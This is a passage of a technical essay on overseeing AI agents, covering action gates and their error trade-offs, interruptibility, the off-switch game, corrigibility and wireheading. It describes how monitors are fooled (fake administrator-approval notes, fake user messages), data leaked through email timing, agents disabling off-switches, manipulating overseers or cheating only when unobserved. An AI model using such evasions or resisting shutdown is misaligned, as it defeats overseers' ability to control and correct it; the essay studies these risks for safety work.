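If the gate blocks only high-risk actions, it misses 5 per cent of violations and falsely blocks 1 per cent of compliant actions. If it also blocks medium-risk actions, misses fall to 1 per cent and false blocks rise to 10 per cent.

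A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the best possible trade-off. With $I$ for the information available to the judge, the gate should block an action when

$$\frac{P(I \mid \text{violation})}{P(I \mid \text{compliant})} > k$$

for some threshold $k$, choosing at random in borderline cases if necessary. Lowering $k$ reduces misses and increases false blocks. Ray uses the lemma to show that no combination of judges or clever wrapper can beat this trade-off with the same information. To do better on both kinds of mistake, the laboratory has to give the judge better information.

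#### Rare violations

A monitor whose error rates sound low can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the gate that blocks only high-risk actions handles a million actions, and 1 in 10,000 is a violation.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Compliant actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 blocks stop a violation. Reviewing each block for two minutes would take about 336 hours in total, and the reviewer may well start approving everything. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

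Blocking medium-risk actions too would catch 4 more violations but wrongly block 89,991 more actions. This might be worth it if a violation meant leaking patient records, but probably not if it meant a duplicate payment. The gate's 5 misses are 5 per cent of violations, so it can't support a claim that violations never happen.

#### Choosing a threshold from examples

The laboratory won't know the percentages in the first table, so it has to set the threshold from examples. Ray does this with conformal calibration. The tester collects $n$ known violations, ranks them by the judge's risk score, and chooses a tolerated miss rate $\tau$. The threshold is the score in position $\lfloor (n+1)\tau \rfloor$, counting from the lowest, and the gate blocks everything at or above it. If future violations resemble the collected ones, the average miss rate will be at most $\tau$. For a task of $H$ steps,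 setting $\tau = \delta/H$ keeps the chance of any miss below $\delta$.

With few examples of violations, this guarantee may be worthless. With 18 examples and a tolerated miss rate of 5 per cent, $(n+1)\tau$ is 0.95, which rounds down to position zero, so no score qualifies as the threshold and the gate has to block everything. At this miss rate, a usable threshold requires at least 19 examples.

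Ray ran into this problem when testing 23 judges on 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. Ray used half of the goals to set the threshold, and at a 5 per cent target every judge had to block everything. At 10 per cent, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate tasks. The judges saw only short instructions, without the history of a real task, so they might do better with more context.

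Attackers can also make future violations look unlike the examples. Ray added a short note to the text shown to the judges, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold unchanged, the miss rate clearly rose for 8 of the 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a similar result from another team, whose monitor held any tool call for human review if it scored at least 3 out of 10. When that team inserted a fake user message, a harmful action's average score dropped from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the action scored too low to be held. Calibrating on ordinary violations therefore gives little assurance that a monitor will catch disguised ones.

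### How blocking changes the agent's next proposal

Suppose the gate blocks a 4,200-euro payment. One agent might ask the manager, and another might try five smaller payments. If both behave identically when nothing blocks them, records of them running without a gate can't show which will be harder to control.

Ray proves this with two systems that each run for two steps. In both, the first action is a violation with probability $q$. If the gate allows it, the second action is always compliant. If the gate blocks it, the second action is still always compliant in system A, but in system B it is a violation with probability $p$. The judge gives every action the same score, so its scores can't distinguish violations from compliant actions.

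To rule out violations completely, the gate has to block the first action in both systems. It can then allow everything in A, but in B it has to block the second action too. The expected number of compliant actions blocked is $1-q$ in A and $(1-q)+(1-p)$ in B. If $p$ and $q are both one half, that is 0.5 in A and 1 in B. Judge scores and runs without a gate are the same for both systems, so no analysis of them could reveal this difference.

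A gate can make fewer false blocks if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In another small model, Ray calculated the lowest average number of false blocks per run that would keep the chance of a violation at or below 5 per cent. It was 0.55 for a gate with such a record, 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and step, and 1.14 for a gate with a fixed threshold.

Ray then ran an agent with 7 billion parameters on 949 attacked tasks, once without a gate, once with a gate whose judge had 3 billion parameters, and once with a gate whose judge had 7 billion.

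| | No gate | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (3.2%) |
| Calls blocked | none | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks, but largely by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger judge disrupted the agent's work much less, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither result would reassure someone who needs an agent that is both safe and useful. The agent was also weak to begin with, so the number of completed tasks might fall further with a more capable one.

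In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, Ray paired each gated run with an ungated run of the same task. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that the gates caused some of the successful attacks by changing what the agent did next. Testing a gate therefore requires running the agent with the gate in place, because replaying old records misses these attacks.

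### The argument that harm is undecidable

Some people argue that computability theory rules out any reliable way to contain an advanced AI system. Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to make this argument about superintelligent machines in 2021.

1. Suppose a procedure could examine any program and its input and always answer correctly whether running the program would cause harm.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $x$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $x$, sealed off so that this does no harm, and then does something harmful.
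3. The new program causes harm exactly when $T$ finishes.
4. The procedure would therefore tell us whether any program finishes, which is impossible. So there is no such procedure.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that is correct for every program. Correct answers about many programs, or about one particular agent, may still be possible.

A gate also doesn't need to predict whether the agent will ever do harm. Suppose the laboratory runs the program from step 2, and the harmful act is a payment of 4,200 euros. Perhaps nobody knows whether $T$ will finish. If it does, the program orders the payment and the gate blocks it. Otherwise, no payment occurs. The gate works in both cases because it examines one action at a time, but it must recognise the harmful action when it comes.

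A gate can classify each action as "acceptable", "unacceptable" or, when it can't determine whether the action is harmful, "unknown", and allow only the acceptable ones. The theorem permits this because such a gate will sometimes block harmless actions. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, which applies the same idea to whole programs. Whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it meets the requirement, and the computer runs the program only if the proof is valid. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even though finding one may be impossible.

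The gate also blocks safe actions and programs that it can't clear. Hempel and colleagues tested a strict version that blocked everything its written rules did not clear. Attacks succeeded about as rarely as before, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of its ordinary tasks, half as many as with the version that could hold effects and judge them later. That version relied on a language model for the later judgement, so its higher completion rate depended on a model that can make mistakes.

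Refusing unknown cases also helps only if the gate runs a check that can return "unknown". Zabolotnii tested a rule for coding agents that allows a file change only if every required check passes, so a failed or unfinished check blocks it. Good results elsewhere can't outweigh a failed check, as they can under a rule that adds up risk scores and compares the total with a threshold. With example weights from published documentation, the adding rule let through 56 of 63 faulty changes. It matched the strict rule once Zabolotnii tuned it so that any single warning would block a change.

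Zabolotnii then had another company's model, which hadn't seen the checks, write 124 new cases. The strict rule let through 35 of the 79 faulty ones because no check covered their faults. The cases were artificial, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often the rule would miss faults in real use. But the problem is general, because a gate can't refuse an action for a danger that none of its checks covers.

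### Complete mediation

All of these results assume that every effect of the agent passes through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. Schneider adds that the agent must not be able to tamper with the gate. Complete mediation is demanding. To enforce Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, for example, an engineer has to find every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones.

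Many gates for language-model agents check tool calls. Hempel and colleagues point out that such a gate checks only the actions that the agent declares as tool calls. If a tool lets the agent write and run a script, the script can change files or contact other computers without another tool call. The gate therefore does not ensure complete mediation, and the engineers can only hope that their set-up has it.

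Their own gate sits at the edge of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains the agent, its tools and every program it starts. Whatever the agent does inside, an effect on the outside has to leave as a file operation, a network request or a message to the user. The checks add about 2 thousandths of a second per operation. Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees, even for an agent that is actively trying to cause harm:

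- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the gate.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the gate releases it.
- Nobody outside ever observes an effect that the gate refuses.

They call this confinement and distinguish it from authorisation, which is the choice of which effects to release. Confinement doesn't ensure that this choice is correct. For example, the gate decides whether the agent may send data by tracing where the data came from, but an agent could defeat the tracing by deliberately encoding the data. The three guarantees would still hold, but the gate might release a stolen password it did not recognise.

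The guarantees depend on three assumptions. First, the agent must have no channels other than those the gate covers, an assumption the laboratory's assurance case also needed. Second, the gate and its host computer must work correctly. Third, the company that runs the agent's language model must not cooperate with an attacker, because the agent has to exchange data with that company's servers and the gate treats this connection as internal. Hempel and colleagues do not claim to prevent escapes from the virtual machine, hidden signals such as the timing of permitted messages, or harm done purely by what the agent tells its user.

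Moving the gate outwards makes the first of these assumptions easier to defend, because a virtual machine has fewer exits than an agent has ways to use its tools. But it also makes each event harder to interpret. A gate on the laboratory's payment tool receives an amount and a payee, whereas a gate at the edge of the machine receives an encrypted web request, which it must decrypt and identify as a payment before it can apply the cap.

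## Stopping an agent while it runs

A gate applies to one action at a time, but sometimes people need to stop the whole agent, as AISI's staff did in July when they ended every run of their security challenge. An interruption is an outside override that stops the agent or replaces its actions for a while. A stop button is easy to build, but it is harder to ensure that an agent doesn't learn from experience to avoid the button or to get someone to press it.

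### Why an agent may avoid or seek interruption

Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which an agent has to cross a warehouse. The direct path leads through a narrow corridor, where someone often has to switch the agent off to stop it colliding with workers. One cell of the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of triggering an interruption, which holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. An interrupted agent keeps losing 1 point per step and misses the 50 points for reaching the goal. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but going to it makes the path longer.

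Suppose the direct path takes 8 steps and the path via the button takes 12. The direct path earns 42 points without an interruption and −100 with one, for an average of −29. The path via the button always earns 38. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore press the button, even if its designers gave it no desire to survive.

An agent can also have an incentive to be interrupted, if it expects to lose points by continuing and an interruption would end those losses. A laboratory agent that loses points for every unpaid invoice, and has no money to pay them, could gain by provoking the manager into switching it off.

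Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. They trained two learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions.

### Safe interruptibility

The theory behind this difference dates from 2016, when *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, described a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can introduce a bias of its own.

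Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, instead of an event in its environment. Let $\pi$ be the base policy, which the agent follows when nobody interferes, and $\pi^{INT}$ the interruption policy, such as "stop moving". The agent then follows the mixture

$$INT^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h_{<t}) = \theta_t I(h_{<t})\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid h_{<t}) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h_{<t})\big)\,\pi(a \mid h_{<t})$$

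Here $I(h_{<t})$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the history calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the chance that the agent obeys the call at step $t$.

Any policy can go into this formula, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. The difficult question is what the agent learns while it follows the mixture. Let $V^{\pi}(h_{<t})$ be the discounted reward that $\pi$ would collect from that point on without further interruptions, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The base policy is safely interruptible if, along the histories that the interrupted agent actually produces,

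$$V^{\pi^*}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero. Either way, the agent eventually behaves as if nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. For every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{INT}$, there must be some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which this holds.

#### Learning from forced actions

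Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of how valuable each action is in each state. When action $a$ in state $s$ earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, each algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent actually takes next. For the robot's decision to go outside, we set $\gamma$ to 1 for simplicity. Once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning always uses the better of the two, so its target is 1 even when someone forces the robot to stop. Sarsa's target is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, or 0.5 on average. Since sorting boxes is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

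Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent keeps exploring, and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use an action drawn from the base policy instead of the action forced by the interruption.

The result also depends on what the software records. Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning, but it ignored interruptions only because Leike and colleagues changed their program to record the action the agent executed rather than the one it proposed. In the corridor, the agent proposes "left" and the interruption replaces this with "up", so the agent stays where it is. If the program records "left", it treats the interruption as part of the environment, and the agent learns that going left often fails, so the corridor looks like a bad path. If the program records "up", it treats the interruption as part of the agent's own behaviour,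 and the agent learns only that going up is useless there.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

An agent that people always stop at the same place never learns what lies beyond it, so $\theta_t$ has to start below 1, and the agent sometimes carries on after someone presses the button. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ no greater than 1. With $c = 1$, about 7 per cent of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but slows the agent's exploration. Most engineers would probably give up part of the guarantee about learning rather than accept an emergency stop that fails by design.

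The guarantee is also unsuitable for planned interruptions. If the laboratory stops its agent at 2 a.m. every night, the agent should avoid starting a payment at 1:59, but an agent that behaves as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong think this case may need a completely different solution.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" extends the weaker version of its result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. AIXI does not qualify, because it may not explore enough to find the best behaviour. The extension is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown, though nobody could build the agent it describes.

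#### Ignoring interruptions and ignoring damage

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is "on-policy". But the repaired Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on the off-switch test and on one in which the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

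| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | no | yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

No algorithm behaves well in both tests. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions does so whether a supervisor or whisky causes them. Designers can avoid this problem by recording damage as a fact about the environment and interruptions as changes to the agent's actions, but they have to know in advance which changes are damage and which are interruptions.

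In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before a real task and aborted the task if the simulated agent cheated. An agent trained with evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest reward, learned to do the task honestly in simulation and cheat in reality. A Q-learning agent cheated in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, even though it earned less reward, because its cheating exposed the flaw in the reward.

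These proofs and tests concern small tables and gridworlds. Developers train many language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward. Leike and colleagues say these methods are not safely interruptible without modification.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility makes an agent disregard interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead examines when an agent has an incentive to keep its off-switch working. The agent tries to maximise value for a human but is uncertain what she values. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

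Suppose the laboratory agent has an invoice from a new supplier. Paying it is worth +10 to the manager with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and not paying is worth 0. The agent's three options are worth:

- *Paying without asking*: $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$.
- *Switching itself off*: 0.
- *Deferring to a manager who never makes mistakes*: $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, because she stops only the bad payments.

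Deferring beats the next best option by 4 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The agent loses nothing by deferring, and it learns about what the manager wants from her decision.

Now let the manager make the wrong decision with probability $p$, whether the payment is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

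$$0.6(1-p)\times 10 - 0.4p \times 10 = 6 - 10p$$

This exceeds 2 only if $p$ is below 0.4. If she decided by coin toss, deferring would be worth 1, and the agent would do better to bypass her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about the action's value $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

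$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi^H$ is the probability that the human allows the action and $C$ is the event that she overrules what the agent would have done alone. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the true value. The second is what the agent would lose if its overseer were as random as lightning.

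#### A confident agent

An agent that is certain about the payment gains nothing by asking. If it is sure the payment is worth +10, paying immediately is worth 10 and deferring is worth $10(1-p)$, so even a tiny error rate is a reason to bypass the manager. More generally, if the agent believes the payment is good with probability $q$, paying is worth $10(2q-1)$ and deferring is worth $10(q-p)$. Deferring beats paying only when

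$$p < 1 - q$$

In this game, the agent prefers asking to paying only if the manager's chance of being wrong is lower than the agent's estimate of its own. If the agent is 99 per cent confident that it is right, the manager has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

An agent is sometimes right to bypass a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But the same calculation would lead a confident, mistaken agent to bypass people when they most need to be able to stop it.

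Designers could try to keep the agent uncertain about what the human wants, but an agent that doubts everything does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent's uncertainty match the evidence. They also concede that in their game the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

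Later work reconsidered how to model human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance first determines how much the action is worth. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this version represents an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, which is an odd way to describe ordinary mistakes. It instead proposes a signalling game, where one player's move can reveal private information to the other. This makes the human more realistic, but an agent still has less reason to defer to her if it is too sure of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

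#### A human who knows less than the agent

Even a perfectly rational person can make a bad decision if she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. Both still want the same outcome and know the rules of the game.

An invented example shows how this can give a cooperative agent a reason to bypass a rational human. One of two suppliers, North or South, has sent an invoice, and one of them has delivered this week. All four combinations are equally likely. The agent knows who sent the invoice, and the manager knows who delivered. The agent can ask "May I pay?" but can't say which supplier it means. Paying the right supplier scores +10, mistakenly paying North scores -1 because North refunds the money, and mistakenly paying South scores -10.

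If the agent always asks, the manager can't tell which supplier a request concerns, and she can average at most 2.25 points. The average rises to 4.75 if the agent pays North's invoices without asking and asks only about South's, because she then knows that any request concerns South. But half the payments to North are mistakes that she could have prevented.

If the agent could name the supplier in its request, asking every time would be best, at 5 points. In this example, the added information gives the agent a reason to defer again, but it may not when the manager can't understand or check what the agent tells her.

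### The shutdown problem

The off-switch game grew out of an earlier question about how to write a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, so that an agent accepts shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it goes along with its creators when they step in to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives to resist. *Corrigibility* sets out four requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

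1. It shuts down safely when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. The same behaviour carries over to any subsystems it creates and to later versions of itself.

One approach, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being shut down. If the laboratory agent expects 50 points from continuing and 0 from shutting down, its designers award it 50 points when someone presses the button. It then has no reason to give up even 1 point to avoid or cause a press, but it also has no reason to give up 1 point to tell the manager that the button is broken. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore also requires the agent to want to preserve the switch. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements.

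*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite approach of giving the agent the goal of being shut down. Such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, which the third requirement is meant to prevent. The paper argues that its proposal can overcome this problem.

#### Recent formal work

An agent with a benevolent goal may still not be corrigible. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. For this agent, a human veto is only a risk that someone will end its work, so it has a reason to weaken the veto whatever its goal is. If the goal is human welfare, the agent has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may still gain by manipulating the few people who hold the veto.

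Clark weighs the harm of this manipulation against its benefit. If 3 people oversee an agent that serves 1,000, and the agent counts everyone's welfare equally, completely ruining the overseers' welfare reduces the total by only 0.3 per cent. Manipulation is then worthwhile for the agent if it increases what the agent achieves by more than 0.3 per cent of the maximum. This threshold depends on treating the goal's maximum and the population's total welfare as equal, which Clark stipulates without evidence. Clark also acknowledges disagreement about how many real systems treat their goals as settled. Clark identifies an incentive, which isn't enough to predict what a particular agent will do.

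Clark's argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem relies on. In 2025, Thornley suggested training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good one-week run to a bad one, but has no preference between any one-week run and any four-week run. With some further conditions, it chooses actions as if the probabilities of different run lengths didn't matter.

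Suppose a run is equally likely to last one week, which is worth 10 points, or four weeks, which is worth 40. Disabling the off-switch subtracts 1 point and guarantees four weeks.

| | One-week run | Four-week run | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Disable the switch | 9 | 39 | 39 |

An ordinary maximiser disables the switch. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column, finds disabling the switch worse in both, and leaves it alone. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't give up 1 point to repair a broken switch. The proposal also depends on whether training can produce these preferences and whether they persist in unfamiliar situations.

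### Keeping the override out of reach

All these models fix the location of the override in advance. In Orseau and Armstrong's formula, it is part of the machinery that runs the policy, and no action can rewrite $\theta_t$, $I$ or $\pi^{INT}$. In the gridworld and the off-switch game, the agent can defeat the override, but only by an action that the designers included in the model.

An agent may be able to affect a real off-switch in ways that nobody modelled. If the laboratory's stop command is a program on the same server as the agent, the agent might delete it while clearing disk space. Even an agent with no incentive to resist interruption could make this mistake, because an agent indifferent to the switch has no reason to avoid damaging it.

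The Singapore Consensus of 2026 makes the modellers' assumption an engineering requirement. Its companion report on agents defines interruptibility to mean that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Developers should build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. The laboratory could use a second machine that the agent cannot access to cut off the server's power or network connection.

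The report also recommends graduated responses, from slowing the agent down to pausing it, isolating it, and finally ending the run. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) says that overseers must track every process an agent has started or handed to other agents, because stopping the first agent may leave the others running. It adds that automated overseers may also need permission to interrupt agents, since they can react faster than people.

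An agent may accept a change to its instructions and still fail to carry it out. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents based on six language models by adding to, revising or withdrawing the user's request partway through a task. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done with the changed request.

Stopping can also leave work half finished. If the manager stops the laboratory agent after it pays an invoice but before it updates the ledger, the next run may pay the invoice again. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for safe ways to resume after an unwarranted interruption. The Singapore report makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. Reversing a payment may require the bank's help.

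## What the fixed channel leaves out

The laboratory agent could delete its own stop command because the command is a file on the server that runs the agent. The fixed-channel model doesn't represent that server. Demski and Garrabrant show what is missing by comparing Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can treat his game as a function from button presses to pictures and search for the best presses. Emmy has no such function, since she is part of her environment and her decisions are facts about it. Her brain is made of the same material as everything around it, so other things in the world can damage it, copy it or predict what it will do. She is also smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it.

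Every real AI agent is in Emmy's position, so all four parts of the dualistic assumption (closed channel, fixed program, separate computation, and actions-only response) can fail. A monitor misses something different in each case.

### Inputs that nobody listed

A closed channel requires a complete list of inputs and outputs. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe an experiment in which the list was wrong. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. A genetic algorithm, which is a program that tests many designs and recombines the best ones, connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. It tested each design as a physical circuit and gave it the score

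$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency over 2 milliseconds, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are its lowest and highest frequencies in that time, and $k$ is a constant. Circuits at or below 60 cycles per second scored only $a$. Layzell rewarded strength separately because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance.

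Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

An oscillator needs no input signal, so a list of this circuit's percepts would have been empty. The algorithm found the radio waves because it kept whatever raised the score, and the score depended only on the circuit's output. Another circuit worked only while the oscilloscope measuring it was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through the instrument. Some stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

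A monitor that recorded only the output would have shown a good oscillator until someone moved a PC. A simulated test would not have helped either, because engineers simulate only the influences they think are relevant. If a system depends on its monitor, as with the oscilloscope, evidence collected with the monitor attached may not apply once somebody removes it.

### Outputs that nobody listed

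An agent's computing also affects the world in ways that the list of actions omits. A processor gives off more heat when it works harder. If the laboratory's server stands next to an incubator, a long night of computing could warm the incubator and spoil the samples, while the history would contain only ordinary tool calls.

Timing can also carry information. The basic model records the order of actions but not the time between them. Suppose the agent sends routine emails and can choose which second of a given minute to send each one. With 60 options, each email can carry $\log_2 60$, or about 5.9 bits, to a recipient who knows the code. The agent could leak a 128-bit secret key in 22 emails, and a gate that checks only their text would not detect it. The laboratory could close this route by releasing all emails at fixed times, if someone anticipated the problem and the delay was acceptable.

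### Sensors that the agent can alter

In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. Each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step, so the agent should keep walking round to water them. One cell contains a bucket. When the agent enters that cell, the bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered. If the agent stays there, it gets the maximum reward while the plants dry out.

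Formally, the channel is still intact, because the agent acts and the environment returns a percept. But the designers believed that percepts reach the agent by a route it can't alter, and that belief is false. The bucket looks the same to the agent as a sprinkler that waters every plant, and Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't a clever solution of that kind.

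Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe the general case with an imaginary device called the delusion box. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The second part acts on the world, which returns a true observation $o^e_t$. The first part is a program that converts it into what the agent receives:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents, all patterned on AIXI, would use the box.

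- *A reinforcement-learning agent* uses it to set its own reward to the maximum of 1.
- *A goal-seeking agent* uses it if faking the observations that count as success takes fewer steps than succeeding.
- *A prediction-seeking agent*, which earns reward for predicting its next observation, programs the box to show something predictable.
- *A knowledge-seeking agent* does not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

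The first case needs only a short calculation. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. It therefore uses the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

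If honest work earns half the maximum reward, the agent switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. It has to be surer if honest work earns more reward. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to learn about the box, and they argue for most of these results informally, without full proofs.

One remedy is to define value over the agent's model of the world instead of its percepts. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this. The paper acknowledges that the approach requires an accurate model, but argues that agents with bad models have simpler problems anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Leike and colleagues describe another remedy, in which the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states too, so that it can detect and discard corrupted observations.

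The second remedy also works for monitors. If the laboratory rewards its agent when the unpaid-invoices folder is empty, the agent can move the invoices elsewhere without paying them. A monitor that reads the same folder will also wrongly report success. The suppliers' records of unpaid bills would reveal the trick, unless the agent can alter those too.

### The anvil argument

AIXI's designers can give it any sensors and tools they like, but its program always stays the same. Critics have argued that AIXI would therefore drop an anvil on its own head. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

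1. AIXI considers only environments that are programs which take in its actions and return percepts.
2. None of these programs runs AIXI, so AIXI has no hypothesis in which an event stops it from choosing or changes how it chooses.
3. A real computer running something like AIXI would stop if an anvil crushed it.
4. AIXI therefore can't represent the main reason to leave the anvil alone, and it will drop the anvil if the result looks interesting or rewarding enough.

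*The Problem with AIXI* calls this symptom "immortalism" and attributes it to AIXI's dualism rather than to its uncomputability.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion does not follow. AIXI doesn't have to understand its own death to avoid the anvil, because some of its hypotheses predict zero reward forever after the anvil falls. Experience could favour these hypotheses. For example, engineers could fit sensors that reduce the reward whenever something hits the computer's casing, and a simple rule that hard knocks are bad would then cover anvils. This approach fails for dangers that give no warning, but any agent that learns by trial and error can fall into a trap it has no evidence about, whether or not it is dualistic.

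Cole Wyeth has worked out another way AIXI could learn about its hardware. Suppose engineers warm the processor slightly, and this turns 30 per cent of the agent's decisions to ask the manager into orders to pay. Under its usual definition, AIXI takes the recorded action as given, as if somebody else had briefly taken over the controls, so it learns what happens after a payment but nothing about the processor. Wyeth's variant ignores the recorded actions and recomputes from its percepts what it would have chosen. It concludes that it chose to ask and that a payment followed. The effect of the warm processor then becomes a rule about the environment, which AIXI is good at learning.

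Wyeth proves that this variant earns as much reward as AIXI would if the corruption of its actions were part of the environment, as long as the corruption follows a computable rule. After enough harmless tampering, the simplest explanation of the corrupted actions would describe the hardware. The same explanation should predict that a crushed processor corrupts every later action, so the agent would avoid the anvil.

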